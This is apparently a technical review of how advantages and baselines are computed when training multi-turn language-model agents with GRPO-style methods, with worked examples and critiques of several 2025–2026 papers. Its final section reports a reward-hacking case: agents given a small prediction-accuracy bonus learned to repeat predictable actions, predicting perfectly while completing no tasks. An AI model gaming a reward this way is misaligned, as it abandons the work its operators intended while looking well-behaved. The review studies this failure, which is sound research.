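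*RTPO* (2026), which presents a training method for agents that take many turns, argues that a shared starting point is not enough to make trajectories comparable, because by turn $k$ they may have reached very different states. Comparing their results then mixes the merit of the current turn with the effects of earlier turns and later luck, so the comparison is not a valid measure of that turn. He et al. make much the same complaint about methods that average returns by turn number.

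Their own return baseline is even cruder because it averages openings and endgames together. In Mini Hanabi, suppose the average return is 3 early in the game, 2 in the middle and 1 near the end. With equal numbers of turns at each stage, the pooled average is 2, so a typical early turn has an advantage of +1 and a typical late turn has an advantage of -1, regardless of what the model wrote.

Subtracting the pooled average, like subtracting any baseline, leaves the expected update almost unchanged, because the average is nearly independent of any one output. The individual advantages are misleading, but their errors cancel over many games, although the added noise means that training needs more games. Scaling does change the expected update, because it changes how much each group counts.

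*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), which trains agents without a checker for their answers, pools all the turns from attempts at one prompt because using a separate standard deviation for each turn number would give turns with small differences in reward the same spread as turns with large ones. Pooling preserves the difference in size. He and colleagues' reasoning term does not preserve it, so scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 would give the same normalised values as the four scores in the table. Centring the scores within each turn and scaling them over the whole batch would keep the accurate baseline without inflating small differences.

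A pooled baseline has also worked well in practice. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to complete tasks across several apps. After each turn it ran the task's acceptance tests and rewarded any increase in the share that passed. It subtracted the average return over all turns of all attempts at the task from the return from each turn, without scaling the result, and added a conventional GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. Because every turn has the same baseline, a turn's advantage exceeds the next turn's by exactly the reward earned on the earlier turn.

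With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method completed 71.5% of tasks on the standard test set, against 66.3% for plain GRPO. GiGPO, which had the same progress rewards but compared turns that had passed the same set of tests, completed 64.5%. With a 35-billion-parameter model the gap was far wider, 78.7% against 57.0%. The experiment shows that a crude pooled baseline can support good training when the rewards themselves identify the useful turns. It doesn't show that pooling is better than matching states, because Ma and colleagues ran GiGPO with its default discount factor of 0.95, which gives later rewards less weight, and they attribute its poor results to this setting.

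Pooling by turn also gives long games more weight in the average, because they contribute more turns. In the Tic-Tac-Toe batch, X's average return is 0.4 over turns but 0.33 over games, because one of the wins took four moves. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out the effect for attempts that either succeed or fail. Let $\Delta$ be the average length of the failures divided by that of the successes. If the trainer normalises over turns instead of attempts, the advantage of a success is multiplied by $\sqrt{\Delta}$ and that of a failure is divided by it. If half the attempts succeed and the failures are twice as long, the advantages change from +1 and -1 to +1.41 and -0.71.

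The baseline used by He and colleagues counts every turn equally, which suits a loss that does the same. However, the objective printed in their paper averages over the turns within each game and then over games, so every game has equal weight. As a result, the weighted advantages do not quite average to zero unless all games are the same length.

### Adding up rewards before or after normalising them

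When rewards arrive at several turns, the trainer can normalise them before or after adding them up. Process supervision, the step-scoring variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, first normalises all the step rewards in the group together. The advantage at a step is then the sum of the normalised rewards from that step to the end. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan and colleagues instead add up the rewards from each turn onward to get the return, then subtract the average return for that player's role. He and colleagues took this half of their estimator from *MARSHAL*.

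The two procedures sound almost interchangeable, but they subtract different baselines. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the individual rewards, and let a game have $K$ turns. Normalising first gives

$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{r_j - m}{s} = \frac{R_k - (K-k+1)\,m}{s}$$

The quantity subtracted from the return is now $m$ times the number of turns left. In the Tic-Tac-Toe batch, X has ten rewards: two of +1, one of -1 and seven zeros. Their mean is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.54.

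| X's game | Sum, then centre | Normalise, then sum |
|---|---|---|
| Win in 3 moves | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.30, 1.49, 1.67 |
| Win in 4 moves | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.11, 1.30, 1.49, 1.67 |
| Loss after 3 moves | -1.4, -1.4, -1.4 | -2.41, -2.23, -2.04 |

Summing first treats the two wins alike. Normalising first favours the quicker win, because each remaining turn subtracts 0.1 from the total before scaling, even though the rules of Tic-Tac-Toe don't penalise longer games. In a batch where X mostly loses, the mean reward would be negative and each extra turn would add a small amount to the total, so the model would learn to prolong games. This is a bias rather than noise, because the number of turns left depends on the moves the model chooses.

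Yuan and colleagues also give a more general reason for their order, which is that rewards at different turns can have very different distributions and so should not be normalised as if they came from one. That is true, but their own method has a version of the same problem. In Mini Hanabi, the expected return falls as turns run out. Normalising first follows that decline by subtracting less from later turns, whereas *MARSHAL* subtracts the same average from every turn. If all games had the same length, normalising first would introduce no bias and might well give the better baseline.

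Chen and colleagues note that normalising first can also give early turns much larger updates than late ones, because their sums include more rewards. If the normalised rewards are roughly independent, a sum of nine has three times the standard deviation of a single reward. To compensate, they divide each sum by the square root of the number of terms. Summing first does not remove this effect when rewards arrive at many turns, because early returns still include more rewards and so vary more. The problem does not arise in Tic-Tac-Toe, which has only one reward.

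### What did separate baselines add in *MARSHAL*?

In Tic-Tac-Toe, X moves first and wins more often. If X's average return is +0.4 and O's is -0.4, the shared baseline is 0, and a win gives X an advantage of +1 even though X was expected to do well. With a baseline for X alone, the advantage is +0.6. SPIRAL, another method of training through self-play, also keeps a separate baseline for each role.

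To test their estimator, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on one game at a time and removed each of the estimator's two parts separately. One variant gave all the turns of a game the same advantage, based on the total return. The other used the same baseline for all roles. They tested every model against strong programs, except in Hanabi, where it played with itself. The table gives the normalised scores on the training game and on a harder, related game, with the first mover's score before the slash and the second mover's after it.

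| Trained on | Tested on | Full method | One advantage per game | Shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Tic-Tac-Toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 74.60 / 24.15 | 82.70 / 31.20 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four | 30.65 / 14.85 | 26.75 / 12.30 | 25.40 / 10.50 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 79.04 / 22.49 | 92.49 / 21.02 | 75.37 / 19.55 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | 63.94 / 62.10 | 32.26 / 31.23 | 35.73 / 21.50 |
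| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 55.55 | 53.20 | 52.50 |
| Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | 33.93 | 30.68 | 32.08 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that both parts are essential. On the harder games the full method won every comparison, and in Leduc Hold'em, a larger form of poker, removing either part cut the score by 44% or more. Results on the training games were mixed. Sharing the baseline raised the first mover's score in Tic-Tac-Toe from 75.30 to 82.70 and barely changed the second mover's. Yuan and colleagues do not explain this improvement, which is too large to come from luck in the 1,000 test games alone but could have come from luck in training.

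Kuhn poker pays only at the end, so the return is almost the same at every turn, and using the variant that gives the whole game one advantage should make little difference. But the first mover scored 13 points more with that variant. Unless the variant also brought back GRPO's scaling, which would change the size of the updates, a gap this wide between two nearly identical estimators suggests that results vary a lot from one training run to the next. The table does not include the spread across runs.

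The Hanabi results fit the theory better. In Hanabi, both players receive the same rewards, so their averages are close and a shared baseline should do little harm. Sharing the baseline lowered performance by three points on Mini Hanabi and about two on Simple Hanabi.

None of these variants normalises the rewards before adding them up, so the ablation does not test whether summing first is better. The only support for summing first is the argument about baselines.

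### Can a shared baseline make training unstable?

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the *STRATAGEM* team) studies models that work together on a task. In one of its systems, a verifier decides whether a question needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it and an answer agent writes the reply. All three receive the same reward at the end, but they act at different times. The search agent, for instance, may be called mostly on attempts that are going badly, so the average reward over its steps can be well below the average over all attempts.

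GRPO normalises every agent's rewards with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation over the steps of agent $k$ only, and let $z$ be the gradient before it is multiplied by the advantage. Feng and colleagues show that the mean squared size of that agent's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \text{a correction}$$

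The fraction is the average squared advantage over the agent's steps. It grows if the agent's average reward is far from the shared mean, or if its rewards vary more than rewards do overall. The correction accounts for any correlation between rewards and gradient sizes, which Feng and colleagues found to be small. Normalising each agent's rewards with its own mean and standard deviation makes the fraction exactly 1.

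Suppose four of five attempts at a question succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the search agent acts only in the failed one. Then $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, while $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are both 0. The fraction is $0.64/0.16 = 4$, so the search agent's gradient is about twice its normal size, and all of it discourages what the agent did. If the agent's rewards were normalised with its own mean and standard deviation, it would receive no update from this group, because all its rewards are the same.

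Feng and colleagues also prove that the gradient grows without limit if the fraction does, but the fraction is bounded in a group of fixed size. No normalised reward in a group of $N$ can be larger than $\sqrt{N-1}$, so the fraction is at most $N-1$. This limit is 4 in their search experiments, which use groups of five, and 7 in their mathematics experiments, which use groups of eight. Mismatched statistics can therefore at most double the typical gradient in the search experiments and almost triple it in the mathematics experiments. Any larger spike must have a further cause, such as growth in $z$ itself.

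The experiments do show steadier training. In the search system built on Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO produced frequent gradient spikes in all three agents, worst in the search agent, and using separate statistics largely removed them. The effect on performance varied much more. The scores below are average success rates over 16 attempts per question.

| Task and model | One shared model: GRPO → *Dr. MAS* | Separate models: GRPO → *Dr. MAS* |
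|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 56.8 → 59.0 | 57.5 → 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 62.3 | 58.1 → 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 → 36.7 | 34.5 → 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 → 42.5 | 28.0 → 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues report overall relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search. Most of the search gain comes from the last cell, where the system trained with GRPO stopped calling the search agent. Without that cell, the search gain is just under 5%. Separate statistics gave a higher average in all eight comparisons, but usually by only two to five points.

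Their ablation uses the same system that collapsed. The score rose from 28.0 to 39.1 when each agent had its own mean, to 42.9 when each had its own standard deviation, and to 43.8 when each had both. Feng and colleagues suggest that the agents' rewards differ more in spread than in average. Either change alone avoided most of the collapse, so the ablation is better evidence about preventing a failure than about how much each change adds when training is already working.

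Only part of the argument in *Dr. MAS* carries over to *Strat-Reasoner*. *Dr. MAS* has no opponents, and its agents' rewards differ because the agents act on different attempts, not because one side of a game has an advantage. *Strat-Reasoner* already centres returns separately for each role and never divides them by a standard deviation, so a mismatch in spread cannot inflate the return term. Its reasoning scores come from one player at one turn, so they don't mix roles either.

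## What goes wrong when raw scores are used as advantages?

A reasoning score between 0 and 1 is never negative, so using it directly as the advantage makes every trace the model writes more likely, including the worst one in the group. In the previous section's example, four traces scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. With raw scores, the trace that scored 0.7 gets an update nearly as large as the best one's, and in the same direction.

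This is not obviously harmful, because the probabilities of all traces must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the total left for the others. Suppose those four traces were the only ones the model could write, each with its own parameter and a probability of 1/4. Sampling a trace with score $S$ then raises its parameter by $\tfrac34 S$ and lowers each of the others by $\tfrac14 S$. If a batch contains each trace exactly once, the four parameters change by +0.1, 0, 0 and -0.1. These are the centred scores, even though the trainer never subtracted the mean.

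If the batch contains only the trace that scored 0.7, raw scores raise its parameter by 0.525 and lower those of the three better traces by 0.175 each. Centring the score on 0.8 instead lowers its parameter by 0.075 and raises the others by 0.025 each. The raw update makes the worst trace more likely, and the model has to sample the better traces later to undo it. Real training resembles this second case because a language model can write far more traces than any batch can cover.

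The two methods give the same update when averaged over all possible batches, because the mean score is a baseline. Any harm from not subtracting it must come from noise in finite batches, or from conditions under which subtracting a baseline changes the average update.

### How much noise do raw scores add?

Let $z$ be the gradient of a trace's log-probability, so that the trace contributes $S z$ to the update. If the size of $z$ is unrelated to the score, the mean squared size of this contribution is

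$$\mathbb{E}\|S z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[S^2]\;\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$$

For the four scores above, the mean square is $(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.49)/4 = 0.645$. Centring the scores reduces this to their variance, 0.005. The ratio is 129, so a typical raw update is about $\sqrt{129} \approx 11$ times as long as a centred one, but the useful part is the same on average. Raw scores would therefore need about 129 times as many traces to estimate the gradient equally well. He and colleagues train on batches of 128, so a whole batch of raw scores would estimate the gradient about as precisely as a single centred score.

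The ratio depends only on how large the mean is compared with the spread:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\text{Var}(S)} = 1 + \left(\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)^2$$

| Signal | Mean square | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.005 | 129 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong; 90% right | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong; 50% right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
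| +1 for a win, -1 for a loss; 70% wins | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

Judges' scores cause the most trouble when used raw because they cluster well above zero. Raw rewards did no harm in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which trained models on science questions with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It compared GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline of 0, which reinforces right answers and ignores wrong ones. The models answered about as many questions correctly with either baseline, whether they trained on 8 questions or 1,024. The choice of rewards helps to explain this result. With rewards of 0 and 1, raw training never gives a wrong answer a positive weight, and it is only a few times noisier unless the model is nearly always right.

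The figure of 129 depends on the assumption that gradient size is unrelated to score. When the two are related, the mean is no longer the baseline with the least noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the general formula:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[S\,\|z\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|^2\big]}$$

This baseline is an average score that gives more weight to traces with large gradients. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes the expected reward as the best baseline only under suitable conditions. But when all the scores lie between 0.7 and 0.9, any weighted average of them does too, so zero is a poor baseline whichever weights are used.

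Extra noise need not make the steps longer. He and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, and they shrink any gradient longer than 1.0 to that length. Both measures limit the size of a step, but if noise makes up most of the gradient, the useful part shrinks along with the rest. The model should then learn slowly and wander rather than break down suddenly. *Zero Collapse* (2026), which studies tasks where the reward drops suddenly to zero, supports this. With plain gradient steps and no baseline, the reward kept falling out of its high range, and adding a baseline largely prevented this. With adaptive step sizes, the baseline made much less difference, and in one test the reward stayed high with and without it in all three runs at every setting.

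### How luck decides between two good moves

Early random errors can reinforce themselves rather than cancel out over later batches, because the model's choices determine what it samples next.

Suppose two moves are equally good and always score 0.8. A single parameter $\theta$ controls the preference between them, and the probability of the first move is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. With learning rate $\eta$, choosing the first move adds $0.8\,\eta\,(1-p)$ to $\theta$, and choosing the second subtracts $0.8\,\eta\,p$. The model begins at $p = 0.5$ with $\eta = 1$, which is far too high for real training but makes the effect easy to see. If the model happens to choose the first move three times in a row, $p$ rises to 0.60, then 0.67, then 0.73. The chance of choosing the same move three times in a row is 40%, compared with 25% for a model that isn't learning.

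The expected change in $\theta$ is zero at every step, as the identity implies, but individual runs still drift towards one move or the other even though both moves score $0.8$. Centring prevents this drift because both scores become $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, so $\theta$ does not change.

Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal because a low baseline commits the model to whatever it has already tried. They tested it on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with fixed payoffs. In one problem the options paid 1 and 0 and the baseline was -1, which has the same effect as paying 2 and 1 with no baseline. After 200 steps, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs had settled on the worse option, depending on the learning rate. Raw reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are a more extreme case, because rescaling them to 1 and 0 puts the baseline at -3.5.

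They also separated this effect from variance. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they set the baseline either 0.5 above or 0.5 below the value that minimises variance, which gives the same variance in both cases. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline found the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the option with reward 0.7. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that curbing committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance.

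These results come from natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen option, and they would be milder with the ordinary method. Suppose a model keeps choosing the same move. Under the natural variant, $\theta$ rises by at least a fixed amount each time, so the probability of trying anything else shrinks exponentially and the model may never do so again. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the increase is proportional to $1-p$. After $t$ repetitions the remaining probability is roughly

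$$1 - p \approx \frac{1}{0.8\,\eta\,t}$$

These probabilities add up to infinity over time, so the model is certain to try the other move eventually. Chung and colleagues also prove a convergence result in favour of the ordinary method. However, the model may not try the other move within a training run of 100 steps.

Even with centred scores, a model can tend to settle on one of several equally good moves. Suppose a position has two good moves that score 1, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad move that scores 0. The mean score is 0.8. If each move has its own parameter, the expected change in that parameter is the move's probability times its centred score, which is +0.10 and +0.06 for the good moves and -0.16 for the bad one. The more common good move gains more, and centring cannot prevent this because it does not change the expected gradient. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning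 in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simple bandit that both REINFORCE and GRPO end up choosing a single option with probability 1, unless a penalty keeps them close to a reference model. Finite batches add random drift, because equally likely correct answers will sometimes appear in unequal numbers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to an urn in which every draw adds more balls of the colour drawn. With centred scores, the drift slows as bad moves disappear and the scores become equal, whereas raw scores keep producing updates even when every trace is equally good.

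### When the average no longer cancels

The baseline identity assumes that the samples come from the model being trained and that the trainer uses the gradient unchanged. Several common parts of a training set-up violate these assumptions.

When raw scores are all positive, clipping can remove the difference between better and worse traces. The clipped objective for a sampled token is highest once the token has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, whatever its score. If the trainer takes enough steps on the same batch, the traces that scored 0.9 and 0.7 both reach this limit. With centred scores, training would have made the higher-scoring trace more likely and the other less likely. The effect is probably small in *Strat-Reasoner*, because He and colleagues go through each batch only once.

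Sampling settings may matter more. He and colleagues generate text at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. They also draw only from the most likely tokens. If the trainer computes gradients from the model's original probabilities, the samples come from a sharper distribution than the one it updates. He and colleagues describe no correction for this.

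Return to the two equally good moves, and suppose the model prefers the first with probability 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, it will choose that move with probability

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.69$$

The expected raw update to $\theta$ is now $0.8 \times (0.69 - 0.60)$, or about +0.07 before multiplying by the learning rate. This is a bias, so a larger batch won't remove it. Each step makes the model more confident, which makes the next samples sharper, and the process repeats. With centred scores, the expected update is again zero.

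Other work supports the direction of this effect. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that training without negative examples gives a model an incentive to stay close to the distribution that produced its samples. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and the variety of their output collapsed more severely than under any other method tested. Variety stayed high when models were trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. The positive-only experiment resembles raw scoring but isn't identical to it, because it discarded negative advantages, whereas raw scoring shifts them upwards.

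The same pull can also be useful. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when the samples don't come from the model being trained, shifting the baseline by a constant can make training more cautious, so that the model favours outputs the data covers well. This could help a model that learns from a fixed set of old games. *Strat-Reasoner* needs this caution less because it collects new games from the current model at every step.

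### Adding a raw score to a centred return

In *Strat-Reasoner*, the trainer adds the reasoning score to a centred return. If it adds the raw score with a weight of 0.2 and the mean score is 0.8, each turn gains $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ on average.

Consider a turn in Mini Hanabi that led to a return of 2 when the average was 2.1. Its return advantage is -0.1. The table shows the hybrid advantage of traces from the same group of four:

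| Score | Raw | Centred only | Centred and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.08 | -0.08 | +0.14 |
| 0.8 | +0.06 | -0.10 | -0.10 |
| 0.7 | +0.04 | -0.12 | -0.34 |

With raw scores, a slightly disappointing turn gets a positive update no matter how the model reasoned. The middle column also shows that with centring alone, the score has almost no effect at this weight. The best and worst traces differ by only 0.04, compared with 0.49 after scaling.

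An offset has its greatest effect when successes are rare. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calculates the weights for rewards of 0 and 1 after a constant shift in the baseline. If the baseline is 0.16 too low and a fraction $p$ of the attempts succeed, a success gets a weight of $1 - p + 0.16$ and a failure gets $-p + 0.16$. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, each failure gets a weight of +0.06. Some methods shift the baseline on purpose, and the paper's example raises it, which penalises failures more heavily.

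The offset adds $0.16^2$, or about 0.026, to the mean squared advantage. If returns in Mini Hanabi typically differ from their average by about one card, the mean squared advantage is already around 1, so the offset raises it by less than 3%. The factor of 129 applies only to the reasoning term. At a weight of 0.2, noise from the offset should be hard to detect amid the noise from the game, although the bias from sharper sampling could still build up from step to step.

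### The ablation in *Strat-Reasoner*

He and colleagues tested raw scores in Mini Hanabi, where a pair of players can score at most 4. They plot the return over about 100 training steps for three versions that all use the reasoning template: one with the full hybrid advantage, one with raw scores, and one with no reasoning signal. The full method's return rose steadily, and for a weight of 0.2 they report a best return of 2.384 and a final return of 2.367. They describe the raw-score version as suffering "substantial training instability" and a loss of performance, while the version with no reasoning signal failed to improve on the baseline. They show the results for these last two versions only as curves, on an axis from 1.7 to 2.5, so the gaps between the versions are at most 0.8 of a card.

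This result agrees with the theory in direction, but it is larger than the theory predicts for a weight of 0.2. He and colleagues don't state what weight they gave the raw scores, and what the experiment tested depends on it. At 0.2, a trace that scored 0.9 gains only 0.02 over an average one, so the raw version should have behaved much like the version with no reasoning signal. To give the score the same influence it has after normalisation, the weight would have to be about 2.45. Every turn would then gain an offset of almost 2, which is half the maximum score, and that could destabilise training. They also describe using the raw scores "directly as the advantage". If this means that the scores replaced the return, the model was no longer being trained to win, and the drop in performance may have nothing to do with normalisation.

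The paper reports no repeated runs either, and a single run can drop for other reasons. With normalisation kept and its weight raised to 0.3, the return peaked at 2.320 and ended at 1.812, so a large fall can evidently happen with normalised scores too. The paper also has no version of the ablation for Tic-Tac-Toe or Kuhn poker, where returns and scores are distributed differently.

Finally, the raw version lacks both centring and scaling. The most useful additional run would have centred the scores and raised their weight to 2.45, which would have kept their influence the same without dividing by each group's standard deviation. If that run had been stable, it would have shown that centring was enough for stability. Scaling has dangers of its own, so we cannot assume that it helped too.

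*ExpRL* (2026) compared three ways of turning scores into advantages. A judge scored steps of a model's reasoning against a reference solution, and the trainer based the advantages on the change from one step to the next, the final outcome or the average of the attempt. All three gave broadly similar results on held-out problems, so the exact form of centring may matter little. However, the comparison did not include raw scores, so it does not show whether centring was necessary.

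### Removing the role baseline from *SPIRAL*

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, report a more dramatic collapse after removing a baseline, though they had no reasoning scores. One model plays both sides of Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, and learns only from wins, draws and losses. For each game $G$ and role $p$, the trainer keeps a running average of the return and subtracts it:

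$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The trainer updates the average before subtracting it, so the current game affects its own baseline. As with the group mean in GRPO, this only shrinks the advantages, here by 5%.

Without this baseline, the model stopped reasoning. Its traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and some of its outputs consisted of little more than the word "bet". With the baseline, traces stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters. Liu and colleagues also tested both versions on problems unrelated to the games:

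| | Without the role baseline | With the role baseline |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning score | 44% → 40% | 40% → 47% |
| Mathematics score | 35% → 12% | no collapse |
| Gradient size | erratic spikes, then near zero | steady at about 0.1 |

The mathematics score crashed at around step 150, and the gradients fell to near zero after step 200. Liu and colleagues say in one passage that the model lost its reasoning within 100 steps and in another that this happened after 200, so the exact timing is unclear. A model that is nearly certain of its output has almost no gradient, just as the updates in the two-move example shrink when $p$ approaches 1, so the small gradients are not a sign of recovery.

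Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient variance, but the arithmetic gives this explanation little support. In their games one side's gain is the other's loss, so raw returns average zero over the two roles, and removing the baseline only makes one role's advantages too high and the other's too low. If the first player wins 70% of the time and there are no draws, the mean squared advantage rises by a factor of only 1.2. For it to rise by a factor of 129, the first player would have to win 99.8% of its games. In an ablation for *MARSHAL*, Yuan and colleagues made almost the same change to a similar model by giving both roles the same baseline, and the model's results in Tic-Tac-Toe were mostly as good as before.

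Two differences in the set-up may explain why the collapse in *SPIRAL* lasted. Liu and colleagues do not average the update over the length of a response, so a long, uncertain trace produces a much larger and noisier gradient than a short answer the model is sure of. Random updates can move the model from long traces to short answers, but once it gives only short answers, the updates may be too small to bring it back. Liu and colleagues also set to zero the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which could have helped restore the reasoning. By contrast, He and colleagues average over tokens and use a penalty of 0.15, so the same noise should be less likely to leave their model stuck on short answers.

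## When does dividing by the standard deviation cause instability?

Two traces that score 0.90 and 0.85 get the same normalised scores as two that score 1.0 and 0.0. If the scores differ by $d$, each lies $d/2$ from the mean and their sample standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{2}$, so $d$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pm\, d/2}{d/\sqrt{2}} = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx \pm 0.71$$

*Strat-Reasoner* draws two micro-rollouts per turn, so its reasoning term depends only on which trace scored higher, not on the size of the gap. Two unequal scores always normalise to ±0.71, so at a weight of 0.2 the better trace gains 0.14 and the other loses 0.14. (They normalise to ±1 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of samples rather than one less.)

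This lets small errors by the judge have a large effect on the update. Suppose the judge's score for a trace varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 from one reading to the next, and one of the two traces is better by 0.05. The judge will then rank them correctly 76% of the time, and the better trace will average +0.37. If it is better by 0.5, the judge will almost never get the order wrong, and the average will be +0.71. A gap ten times larger therefore produces less than twice the average update. When the two traces are equally good, chance decides which gets +0.71 and which gets -0.71.

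One advantage of using only two samples is that it limits how large a normalised score can be. With the sample standard deviation, no normalised score in a group of $n$ can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two samples, 1.5 for four and 14 for two hundred. The reasoning term in *Strat-Reasoner* can push a turn in the wrong direction, but never by more than 0.14. *Strat-Reasoner* also applies the weight after normalising, so a smaller weight gives the scores less influence. If a trainer instead adds a small bonus to the reward and then normalises the total, the size of the bonus may make no difference.

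### A bonus of at most 0.1

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents with such a bonus and nearly every one of them stopped doing its task. At each step the agent predicts what it will observe next: where it will be, whether it will see any objects, and the state of any container. A program then checks the prediction against the actual observation and gives it an accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. No judge is involved and nothing scores the reasoning, so the signal is more reliable than the one in *Strat-Reasoner*. The bonus is the change in accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$:

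$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total bonus is at most 0.1, while the reward for completing the task is 10. The formula resembles a kind of reward shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof does not cover a score that depends on the agent's own predictions.

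Most runs used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Others used WebShop, where the agent buys a product and gets a graded score for how well it matches the request, and HiddenRule-Gym, an artificial puzzle of rooms and devices. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wang lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished, and published cryptographic fingerprints of the predictions before the runs ended. Some predictions were wrong. For instance, Wang expected the largest model to go longest without collapsing, but it collapsed before the 4-billion-parameter model.

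The problem begins when all the attempts in a group fail. Their rewards are then identical except for the bonus (and a small penalty for invalid actions, ignored here). If attempt $i$ collects a total change in accuracy of $s_i$, its reward is a constant plus $\lambda s_i$, and normalising gives

$$\frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $s_i$. The coefficient has disappeared. The following example uses four attempts:

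| Change in accuracy | All fail, $\lambda = 0.1$ | All fail, $\lambda = 0.001$ | Top attempt succeeds, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.22 | +1.22 | +1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | -0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | -0.50 |
| 0.2 | -1.22 | -1.22 | -0.50 |

The bonus is small enough to be negligible as long as one attempt succeeds. But when every attempt fails, the bonus determines the whole update, which is about as large as an update from a real success.

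Wang's trainer makes this worse by treating each step as a separate sample. It pools up to 200 steps from four attempts and normalises each step's bonus, so the limit on the episode's total does not prevent large advantages. In failed groups, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, both positive and negative, which would be impossible with only four samples.

To test the algebra, Wang varied the coefficient on ALFWorld with the 4-billion-parameter model:

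| $\lambda$ | Largest advantages | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

These results alone cannot prove that the prediction bonus caused the collapse, because $\lambda$ would also have cancelled out if the penalty for invalid actions had dominated the spread. But agents trained with the penalty and no bonus never collapsed.

### Perfect predictions and no successes

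Training with the bonus seemed to work at first. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 34.4% at step 25, began to decline at about step 45 and fell to zero by step 85. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 40.6% and reached zero at step 65, and the smallest model was at zero by step 30. All three ended with perfect prediction accuracy and episodes that ran until the step limit.

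An agent acting at step $t$ can no longer change $\Phi_{t-1}$, so it can earn more only by making $\Phi_t$ high. An easy way to do this is to choose actions with predictable results. Wang replayed the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that it visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made far fewer invalid actions, so it would have looked better than the healthy model on simple checks of behaviour. The study's title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to avoid surprise don't just sit in a dark room.

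The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that stays in predictable situations completes fewer tasks, so more groups have no successes and the bonus determines more of the updates. In a run with groups of eight, the share of groups with no successes rose from just over half to 100%.

Wang then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on ALFWorld, first averaged over the last six checks during training and then measured over 140 games with the final model.

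| Training method | End of training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, with scaling | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Bonus, with scaling | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Bonus, centring only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
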